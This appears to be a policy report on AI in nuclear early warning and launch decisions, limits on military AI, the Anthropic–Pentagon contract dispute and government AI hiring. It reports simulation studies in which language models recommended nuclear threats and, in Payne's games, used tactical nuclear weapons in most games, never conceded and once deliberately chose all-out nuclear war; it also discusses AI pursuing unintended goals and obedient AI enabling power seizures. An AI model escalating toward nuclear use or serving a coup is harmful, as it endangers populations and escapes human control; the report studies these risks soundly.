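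The Petrov case is good evidence against connecting sensors directly to missiles, but fairly weak evidence against using AI in early warning. Petrov may not have prevented a nuclear war on his own, since he had no authority to launch and his superiors might have rejected the alarm even if he had passed it on as real. His good judgement also doesn't show that officers in general are reliable, because a colleague might have reported an attack. A well-designed program could also have applied some of his reasoning, for example by requiring confirmation from radar.

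### The harder trade-off in warning and advice

Some uses of AI might well have helped in 1983. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether the object is a missile. Other programs could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or find patterns in sensor readings that suggest a malfunction. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine data from satellites, radar and other intelligence sources.

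Agahi's main worry is that detecting a launch is much easier than knowing whether it is a threat, which depends on political and military context that an AI system may lack. But banning AI from all of nuclear command and control would give up a chance to prevent false alarms. A government could greatly regret that, so the wider ban isn't clearly low-regret.

A better limit would reflect which errors do the most damage. If AI wrongly dismisses a real attack, the state may lose its land-based missiles but can still retaliate from its submarines, whereas if AI wrongly confirms an attack, the leader may start a war. This favours letting AI cast doubt on an alarm but never confirm one by itself. An enemy might exploit such a rule by making a real attack look like a sensor fault, but the risk of retaliation from the surviving submarines would outweigh the likely benefit.

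The United States already looks for confirmation of an attack from two different kinds of sensor, normally satellites and radar. AI could undermine this safeguard without anyone intending it. If one model processes both data streams, a flaw in the model can make both appear to confirm the same false attack. Keeping the streams separate until a person has seen each would slow warning somewhat but preserve most of the value of having two kinds of sensor.

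AI advice during a crisis seems easier to give up. Military planners prepare options years ahead, and a president with ten minutes to decide has little time to discuss a model's predictions. Staff are more likely to use language models in planning, where a bad assumption could go unnoticed until a crisis.

### The case for an automated response

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin made the best-known argument for automation in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019). They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were leaving American leaders too little time to detect an attack, decide what to do and give the order. An enemy that believed it could strike before the president responded might be tempted to try. They proposed an AI-based system that would detect an attack and direct a response that leaders had chosen beforehand.

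There is some evidence that automation could strengthen deterrence. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible, because people have less opportunity to back down. If that is right, a ban has a drawback even for a state that never expects to fire.

But a state can retaliate without responding in ten minutes. The United States has 14 submarines that carry nuclear missiles, and an attacker would have to find and destroy every one at sea to escape retaliation. Each British prime minister writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government, so a person would still decide whether to retaliate. Even Perimeter, the Soviet system that gave the "dead hand" its name, reportedly left the final step to a small crew in a bunker. Leaders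 would switch it on in a crisis, and if it detected signs of nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command, it would pass launch authority to the crew.

More survivable communications and clear lines of succession would also address the problem Lowther and McGiffin raise, without creating a system that a false signal or a cyberattack could set off. A president could also rule out launching under attack, which would remove most of the time pressure but would mean accepting the possible loss of the land-based missiles.

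The argument for automation is stronger for a country with few weapons and no reliable submarines. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law provides for an automatic and immediate strike if an attack endangers its command system, though it doesn't specify that a machine would order the strike. For now, the ban puts the larger powers at little disadvantage, mainly because of their submarines. That disadvantage would grow if new technology made submarines easy to find.

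### Why human approval may not be enough

Suppose a president sees a screen that gives a 97% probability of attack, recommends one strike and counts down from six minutes. A person is formally in control, because the president has to press the button. But the president has no separate evidence, no time to find any and no obvious reason to think the machine is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output, makes refusal even less likely.

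The officers who assess the warning face the same problem. If they examine independent evidence and catch nine out of ten false alarms, only one in ten reaches the president, but every false alarm gets through if they simply endorse what the software reports. Adding more people to the chain doesn't help much if everyone relies on the same estimate.

Human control is therefore useful only if people have evidence that did not pass through the same model, enough time to consider it, and authority to refuse without ruining their careers. The system should also be designed not to launch if nobody responds. A system that launches unless someone stops it would technically allow human intervention, but a broken phone line could then cause a launch. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational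 safeguards.

### Language models in simulated crises

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy to test what advice eight language models might give. In 76 of them, the model advised a nuclear-armed state in a crisis and had five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. Jensen and colleagues varied the country and the wording, shuffled the options and asked every question five times, which gave about 380,000 responses across all the scenarios.

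The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of crisis responses, but recommended nuclear threats much more often. The share of responses that chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Across all models, this share averaged 31% when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may reflect real differences in strategy rather than bias.

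The answers were also inconsistent. Models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of crisis prompts, and for 24% of prompts they recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Google's Gemini was the most consistent model in crises but also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9%, so a consistent model isn't necessarily a cautious one.

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew.

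In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets on or near a battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war happened three times. The accident rule caused two of these wars, and Gemini deliberately chose the third.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

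Part of the gap between nuclear use in under 2% of responses and in 95% of games arises because each game includes many decisions. Payne's games averaged about 31, counting both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it. The rest probably comes from the design of the games. The models were playing to win against an opponent who also escalated, and in some scenarios they were told that an opportunity might not come again.

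Rivera and colleagues found similar results in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), which had earlier models run fictional countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Developers have since replaced all of those models and released newer versions of most of the models in the 2026 studies.

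These results can't tell us how often a government with AI advisers would use nuclear weapons. Neither 2026 study tested people on the same scenarios, so we don't know whether the models were more aggressive than human players would have been. Multiple-choice questions also leave out much of what advisers do, such as asking for more information or proposing a private message to the enemy. Payne's scenarios are deliberately artificial, and he notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

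A simulated game can disprove a general claim that a model is safe. A government that tested GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would have thought it restrained, but real nuclear crises have deadlines. That is a good reason not to use such models for crisis advice until much broader tests exist, particularly as leaders would lose little by doing without them.

### What governments have promised

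Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, as Jensen and colleagues note. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. The promises differ in how much they cover.

On 16 November 2024, China and the United States affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement covers authorising the use of these weapons, but not the warnings or advice that inform the decision. Britain and France go further. Their policy is to maintain human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions. The United States used very similar language in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

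Congress also made it US policy, in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The provision is a statement of policy with no penalty attached, and it barely addresses the warnings and advice that a president receives.

The broadest text is UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In it, the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice. Such resolutions don't bind states.

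According to the United Nations, the resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine states that voted against it have nuclear weapons: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Four of those six had already promised some form of human control, so they probably objected more to the Assembly's wider demands, or to its involvement at all, than to the principle. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* connects the American vote to the Trump administration's general dislike of international controls on AI.

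Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The conference that reviews the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty then ended without an agreed document. Perry World House nevertheless thinks that agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may have better prospects than other nuclear or AI agreements.

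Talks between China and the United States give this view some support. In September, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). In November, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

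The Shenzhen understanding is broader than the 2024 statement because it extends beyond nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer. "Involved" could mean that a person makes the decision or merely that someone is watching a screen. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

### Is a promise worth making if nobody can check it?

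Outsiders could not easily check any of these promises. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether a computer sends its output to an officer or straight to a launcher, which depends on software and wiring inside a state's most secret facilities. An inspector who saw enough to be sure might also learn how to attack the system, and the state could change the software after the visit. Tracking AI chips wouldn't help much either, because an automatic launch system could run on very little computing power.

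A state would gain very little by secretly breaking a promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, whereas undetected cheating on most arms control agreements brings an advantage. A secret automatic launch system deters nobody, because the enemy doesn't know it exists. If the state reveals the system to deter the enemy, it also reveals that it has broken its promise. The remaining benefit is retaliation after deterrence has failed, which submarines can provide. The state would also risk its own system starting a war by mistake.

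A state whose nuclear weapons could survive a first strike therefore has good reason to leave its launch decisions to humans, whatever its rivals do. It doesn't need to trust them, so the lack of verification matters much less than it would for a treaty to cut missile numbers.

The promise is still useful because legislators and officers can hold their own government to it when they review a new system. It also gives rivals a reason to discuss details. Governments could publish what independent evidence they require to confirm a warning, whether AI may recommend a strike, and what happens if nobody responds. Other countries couldn't confirm all of this, but they could compare it with contracts, budgets and military exercises, and ask about any inconsistencies.

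A promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions is least likely to hold in a country that expects an enemy to kill its leaders and destroy its weapons at the start of a war. For North Korea, believable assurances that nobody is planning such an attack would probably help more than another UN vote.

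## What other limits on military AI would cost little?

Most military AI has nothing to do with launching nuclear weapons. A state could adopt several useful limits on it and lose little, even if no other state did the same. It could test systems before using them, keep the means to stop them, and leave any decision to widen a war to people. Requiring a person to approve every shot would put a state acting alone at a much greater disadvantage, because it would be slower than its enemy. Other limits would make it harder for a leader to use obedient machines against the public. These would have almost no effect on the state's ability to fight, but they could delay useful government work.

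### What armed forces use AI for

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sorts weapons by how they select targets. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action. If a person supervises it and can intervene, it is "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected.

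Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy enemy radars on its own since the early 1990s, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out. Russia's V2U, first reported in 2025, can apparently use AI to choose targets even without radio contact. Some American drones can fly a whole mission alone, but their operators still decide whether to attack. Whether a weapon counts as autonomous therefore depends on military policy as well as engineering, and a commander could change that policy overnight.

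Armed forces also use AI to combine intelligence, suggest targets and draft plans. These programs don't fire weapons, so rules written for weapons may not cover them, even if a tired officer approves everything they suggest. AI can also find flaws in an enemy's software and write code to exploit them. Directive 3000.09 exempts cyber weapons from its review process, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

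### How conventional AI could lead to catastrophe

Opposing military AI systems could react to each other faster than people can follow. Suppose each side's software answers an attack with one 20% larger. If each reply takes 30 seconds, then after ten minutes and 20 replies the attacks would be about 38 times their original size. If both sides have nuclear weapons, an unplanned clash could become a nuclear crisis.

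This has not happened between armed forces, but something similar happened between trading programs on 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes. The fall stopped after an exchange paused trading in one important futures contract for five seconds. Two armies have no exchange to call a pause, so each would have to build its own way to pause.

A state could also lose control of its own weapons. Thousands of drones running the same software may all make the same mistake at once, unlike soldiers, who make different mistakes, and a single hacker may be able to take control of them all. More capable AI could pursue goals that its operators did not intend. The software on most current drones is too limited for that, so this worry applies mainly to future AI agents that direct many weapons.

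People could use military AI to seize power without the AI malfunctioning. A small group that wants to take over a country normally needs thousands of other people to cooperate. In August 1991, the leaders of the Soviet coup wanted an elite unit to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup soon collapsed.

AI could weaken this protection. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that soldiers and civil servants have their own values, a duty to uphold the law and a fear of prosecution. A government could build AI systems that always obey, and a few such systems might eventually do the work of whole departments. Armies still need people to supply and repair their machines, so a coup carried out mostly by robots is not imminent. Using AI to watch and prosecute opponents requires far less hardware and could come much sooner.

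### Testing before fielding

Testing should show how a system behaves when an enemy jams its radio, hides from its sensors or feeds it false information. The state that does the testing gets much of the benefit. In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied airmen. The batteries were operating largely automatically, and their crews had learned to trust them. Better tests in crowded airspace might have revealed the danger to friendly aircraft before the war.

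Under Directive 3000.09, senior officials must review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before use. The experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) thought the latest revision added no major new limits and made this review easier to complete by providing a flowchart and a working group. This is decent evidence that the review imposes little burden.

The best objection to such limits is that they cause delay. Drone designs and jamming methods in Ukraine can change within weeks, so a weapon that spends a year in testing may be obsolete when it arrives. The United States is also in a hurry. A November memo schedules a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating in October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

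The length of testing should therefore depend on how much harm a failure could do. A small drone that can destroy one vehicle needs much less testing than software that directs a thousand drones. Officials could waive the full tests in an emergency, as long as the waiver expires after a few months. Human Rights Watch (2023) wanted the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers and make its reviews transparent. It also noted that the directive doesn't cover the CIA.

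In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the review process into law and create a database of failures and near misses. The bill would also make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking these systems against "adaptive adversaries". But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Cutting spending on testers while buying more autonomous weapons would probably cost more than it saves.

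Even with good tests, a state can't know how its software will interact with an enemy's, because it doesn't have the enemy's software. It can only simulate a range of opponents and keep a way to stop the system if something unexpected happens.

### A person who can halt the system

The Senate committee's draft would require a way for operators to intervene in an attack or end it, manual control as a fallback, and records of how the system chose its targets. These features add some expense and weight. They are also useful in ordinary military operations, since a commander may need to call off an attack when friendly troops move or a ceasefire begins.

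The main objection to a halt command is that it needs a communications link, which an enemy can jam or imitate. A weapon that stops whenever it loses contact would be useless against a competent opponent, and one that accepts a forged halt command could do more harm than good.

Limits set before launch solve much of this problem. The operator can confine a drone to a set area and have it land or disarm itself after a set number of minutes, neither of which needs a link. These limits rule out some attacks on targets that leave the area, but they also protect the state's own forces from stray drones. A halt switch is easier to build for command software, which usually runs on computers the state controls, and it matters more there.

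The switch is useful only if people are willing to use it. In a study published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for automation bias in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then saw advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answers.

Participants who knew the least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and the effect of knowledge levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course might therefore make operators more trusting without making them better at spotting errors. Participants also responded to descriptions of the AI adviser as highly competent or well tested, so a successful testing programme could make operators slower to use the halt switch.

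The participants were members of the public answering a survey, with no lives at stake, so the size of the effect in a real command post is unknown. The Patriot shootdowns suggest that training doesn't remove the problem. Armed forces could run exercises in which the AI is sometimes wrong and measure how often operators catch the errors. These exercises are cheap and would give better evidence of human control than a written rule that someone must be "in the loop".

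### When restraint depends on the rival

Frost (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that Western concern about AI will not make China and Russia slow down, so unilateral restraint would create a disadvantage and get nothing in return. That is true of only some restraints. The table shows invented payoffs for one state, compared with neither state restraining itself. The rival state has the same choices and payoffs.

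| What the state does | Rival adopts the restraint | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Tests weapons before fielding them | 3 | 2 |
| Skips the tests | 1 | 0 |
| Has a person approve every shot | 3 | −3 |
| Lets weapons fire without approval | 2 | 0 |

Testing leaves the state 2 points better off whatever the rival does, because most of the benefit comes from fewer failures of the state's own weapons. A state can therefore justify testing without a treaty.

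If two rival states both require human approval of every shot, both benefit because they have more time to prevent an accidental war. A state that requires it alone loses 3 points, because its weapons react too slowly and stop working when the enemy jams their link to the human operator. If *q* is the chance that the rival will also require approval, requiring it has an expected payoff of 6*q* − 3, and not requiring it has an expected payoff of 2*q*. The state should require approval only if it thinks *q* is above 75%.

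Even complete confidence might not be enough. If firing freely against a slower rival were worth 4 points instead of 2, each state would do better by abandoning the rule while the other kept it. An agreement would then need a way to catch violations quickly, which would be very difficult because a state could switch from human approval to automatic fire with a software update.

Halt switches are like testing in this respect, as are the other limits on what a state's own AI may decide. Governments should be much more cautious about any rule that slows their defences against incoming missiles or drones.

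### No AI authority to widen a conflict

Under this limit, AI could act within a mission that people have approved but could not expand it. A commander would decide whether to attack a new country, a new category of target or a new kind of network, and political leaders would decide whether to use force at all. AI could still suggest any of these actions.

The limit would put a military at little disadvantage, because such decisions rarely have to be made in seconds. Defences could still shoot down incoming missiles, since that does not widen the war. The limit would matter most in cyber operations, where an automatic counter-attack might hit computers that the attacker had taken over in a hospital or a neutral country.

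There is some evidence that AI would make these decisions differently from people. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared 214 national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed on many choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario strongly affected their answers. The study used one scenario and older models, so it is weak evidence of how large the difference would be now. Still, it supports keeping the choice with people when waiting does so little harm.

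Defining "widen" is harder. Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation, which scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether Directive 3000.09 lets the drones hunt for individual tanks nearby. A commander could settle such questions before launch by specifying an area, a time and a maximum number of targets. Some cases would remain unclear, but even a vague rule would prevent the worst outcomes, such as software starting a war with an uninvolved country.

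### Systems that refuse unlawful orders

A "law-following" AI refuses orders to break the law and doesn't use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. Such an AI would partly restore the check that human soldiers provide, and Winter and Bullock already recommend it for governments.

The main military drawback is that the system would sometimes refuse lawful orders. Suppose one order in 10,000 is unlawful, and the system refuses every unlawful order and one in 1,000 lawful ones. It would then refuse about ten lawful orders for every unlawful one. An enemy might also learn to cause refusals, for example by making a military vehicle look like an ambulance.

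One remedy is to send a refused order to a human officer, who can carry it out without the AI. A lawful order would then be delayed but not blocked, and an unlawful one would still need a person willing to obey it. The delay could be deadly in combat, but it matters much less for an order to detain a legislator or fire on a crowd at home, since a legitimate government rarely needs a machine to do either within seconds. A requirement limited to domestic use of force therefore looks low-regret, but one covering all combat does not yet.

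The law also has gaps, and LawAI notes that a clever AI could find and legally exploit them. A leader might also order engineers to retrain the system. The requirement would need a second rule that no official can change the model alone, and a record of every change, open to inspectors outside the chain of command.

### Legislative approval for major deployments

LawAI proposes that Congress ban AI by default from a list of sensitive government tasks and then approve particular systems by ordinary legislation. The list might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of the military at home. The president would describe each system to Congress, including its test results, its safeguards and who may use it. Congress could attach an expiry date to an approval. Narrow AI systems and prototypes would be approved in advance. Officials who knowingly broke the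 ban could face prosecution.

This would hardly hinder the military in a foreign war, because nearly everything on the list is domestic. The serious drawback is that Congress is often deadlocked, so a useful system for investigating fraud might wait years for a vote. LawAI considers this concern reasonable but thinks an automated executive branch without congressional oversight would be worse. It suggests a new office of technical experts to advise Congress.

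Congressional approval is also a weak check when the president's party controls both chambers. Keeping the list of uses that need it short would reduce the burden and keep most of the benefit. Domestic military deployments and mass surveillance are good candidates for the list because abuse there could be hard to reverse. Ordinary criminal investigations are more doubtful.

The American executive expects to proceed with the Autonomous Warfare Command with or without Congress. The memo on the command directs officials to consult Congress about new powers by the end of December. Vincent reports that the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't legislate.

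### Hotlines and incident agreements

Rivals can also agree in advance how to handle accidents. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required their ships to keep clear of one another, signal their intentions and avoid mock attacks. Officers from both navies met every year to discuss violations. Dangerous encounters became less common, although better political relations may be part of the reason.

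In 2021 Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. States might publish rules for how their drones behave near foreign ships, or keep autonomous weapons out of certain areas. This would make accidents less likely and help the other side judge whether an incident was deliberate.

The strongest objection is that a rival may not answer a call. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined one from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Chinese officials have also long suspected that rules for close encounters encourage American forces to come close. An attacker could also claim that a deliberate strike was a software error.

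A hotline needs two parties to be useful, but a state loses very little by offering one. The channel for AI incidents that China and the United States agreed to create in September would be worth having even if it worked only some of the time. Its value will depend on what each side knows about its own systems. A frightened rival may not believe a government that says it doesn't know why its drone fired, but good records can let that government explain the cause within an hour.

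### What the rules require now

Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapon systems to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The United States has deliberately left that phrase vague, arguing that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. In June 2026, Trump ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). His memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, and that work was still under way in July.

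International rules are weaker. The United States launched a non-binding Political Declaration on the military use of AI in 2023, and nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, though neither China nor Russia did. The declaration calls for rigorous testing, training against automation bias and the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Much the same measures seem to have little downside for a state acting alone.

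The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have lost support from the major powers. China endorsed the statement from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, but not the one from Seoul in 2024. Neither China nor the United States signed the statement from the third, in Spain in February 2026.

Parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. The UN hoped for a binding treaty by 2026, but Just Security found that disagreement over definitions was still a major obstacle in mid-2026. The convention's expert group had a mandate to prepare proposals for the review conference in November 2026. The convention works by consensus, so one military power can block a treaty there, and a new protocol would bind only the states that joined it. Governments have little reason to delay unilateral measures with few downsides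 until these talks succeed.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the US government concerns two limits of this kind that the company tried to set by contract. This account comes mostly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms allowed the Pentagon to use the models for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

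In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic kept its restrictions on autonomous warfare and surveillance but gave up most of the others. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it. The formal designation came on 3 March.

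The government mainly argues that elected leaders should decide how the armed forces fight, within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto. Under Secretary Emil Michael also feared that Anthropic might make its software stop working. He said that the company had suggested officials could call it for permission in urgent cases, and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Thayer (2026) wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the Pentagon faces real uncertainty if a critical supplier reserves control over lawful operations. This concern is serious because a commander can't easily replace an AI system in the middle of a battle.

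The courts reached different results under different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law in that case concerns an adversary who might sabotage a system, and the court found that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it. The court also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. It noted that the day after the designation, Michael told Amodei they were "very close" to a deal.

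On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this designation rests on a 2018 law whose broader definition covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product. The majority held that good intentions make no difference. The Pentagon would need new versions of Claude, and Anthropic would shape their behaviour through training. On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions.

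Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deception and subversion, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same treatment. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

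The two limits seem to have hindered the military little while they were in force. During that time the Pentagon cleared Anthropic for classified work and signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million, and the company says its government customers gave only positive feedback outside the talks over the limits. This is weaker evidence about the future. The limit on autonomous warfare would hinder the military more as the United States built more autonomous weapons, particularly if their software came from one company. The limit on mass surveillance of Americans would not obviously hinder it in a war abroad.

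If Congress set the limits by law, the government could no longer object that a company was overruling elected leaders. Every supplier would work under the same rules, and the Pentagon would know them before it bought anything. The Senate committee's draft would partly do this for autonomous weapons, but the Arms Control Association notes that the draft's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills.

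## How can governments hire and keep people who understand advanced AI?

Governments can get more AI specialists by paying some of them outside the normal civil-service scale, hiring them faster, and temporarily borrowing people who would not take a permanent job. This would cost very little compared with what governments already spend on technology. In the United States, the main obstacle is now that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a small budget and no permanent director.

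### Why other measures need specialists

Almost every other precaution depends on officials who understand AI. Without them, a government can't tell whether the tests described in safety disclosures are any good, or recognise the warning that should trigger its plan to restrict AI.

Testing a model is also harder than running a standard exam. According to IFP's cost estimate for CAISI, a model's results depend on the software and tools around it, so testers have to experiment to find the best it can do. They then read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to check whether it found an answer by brute force, or failed only because the question was faulty.

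The US government was short of this expertise in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proved much better at cyberattacks than earlier models. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of the banks. Weeks later, the agency that defends critical infrastructure against cyberattacks still had no access to Mythos. IFP points out the government had been warned for more than a year that such models were coming.

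### Why specialists are scarce

Pay is the most obvious problem. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), compares federal salaries with those at AI companies. In 2025, the highest salary on the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale, was $195,200, and total pay including bonuses normally could not exceed $250,600. The median software engineer at an AI company earned over $500,000.

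CAISI's planned salaries are lower still. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests 34 new CAISI posts. Three are for support staff, and the other 31 would pay either $143,913 or $169,279. Those 31 salaries average about $152,000, less than a third of the industry median. Conflict-of-interest rules may also force recruits to sell most of their shares in technology companies, which would cost some people more than the lower salary would.

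Hiring is also slow. Federal agencies take about 100 days on average to fill a post, and a security clearance can add many months. Federal jobs usually require citizenship, but Mahmood says most staff at American AI developers are foreign nationals. Rigid pay grades reward rank and length of service, so a 26-year-old who has trained frontier models may qualify for less pay than a generalist with a long career.

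Specialists who join government may also lose access to the tools they need. In 2025 US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, acquired 28 advanced AI chips for classified work, while commercial data centres were routinely installing tens of thousands of the same chip. Central Command's chief data officer called the 28 chips "a really huge, significant amount of compute capability".

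Finally, government jobs have become less secure. In early 2025 the Trump administration dismissed many probationary employees, including recent technology hires. CAISI's new director started in April 2026 and left within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). His replacement resigned after a few months.

### Staff, budgets and pay today

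The table compares CAISI with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI. UK AISI and the AI Office published their figures in 2025.

| Body | Staff | Yearly budget | Specialists' pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 20–30 | $10 million, or about $15 million with a loan | About $144,000–169,000 in the planned posts |
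| UK AISI | Over 100 technical staff, plus others | £66 million | About £65,000–145,000 |
| EU AI Office | Over 125, including lawyers and policy staff | Part of the Commission's general budget | EU staff scales, from about €4,000 a month for graduates on contracts |

By October 2026 the US government had renamed CAISI as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most budget documents use the older name.

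Winter and Bullock say that UK AISI has received roughly ten times as much funding as its American counterpart, CAISI. That is about right for total funding since the two bodies began, which Mahmood puts at over $330 million for UK AISI and $30 million for CAISI. The yearly gap is smaller. ABC News reports that CAISI's $10 million budget is about an eighth of UK AISI's, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. CAISI has also been spending a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund over two years. If we count half of that loan, UK AISI has between five and six times as much to spend each year.

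Britain's pay is less impressive than its budget, since its top salary of £145,000 is roughly the same as the US General Schedule's limit. UK AISI has still recruited well from leading AI companies, which suggests that a good research environment and early access to models can make up for part of the pay gap.

The EU has different difficulties. Winter and Bullock want it to hire faster and resist political pressure to give each member state its share of the posts.

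### How much bigger should CAISI be?

IFP estimated that CAISI would need $26 million a year to run basic tests and set basic standards, and 184 staff and $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it. In its August report, IFP called the larger figure a minimum, because managing the automation of AI R&D would probably take much more. Mahmood's AFPI proposal is for $50–100 million. The similar figures suggest that the idea has support on the right as well as among technocrats, since AFPI is close to the Trump administration and IFP is nonpartisan. The two estimates are not fully independent, because both start from the same list of tasks.

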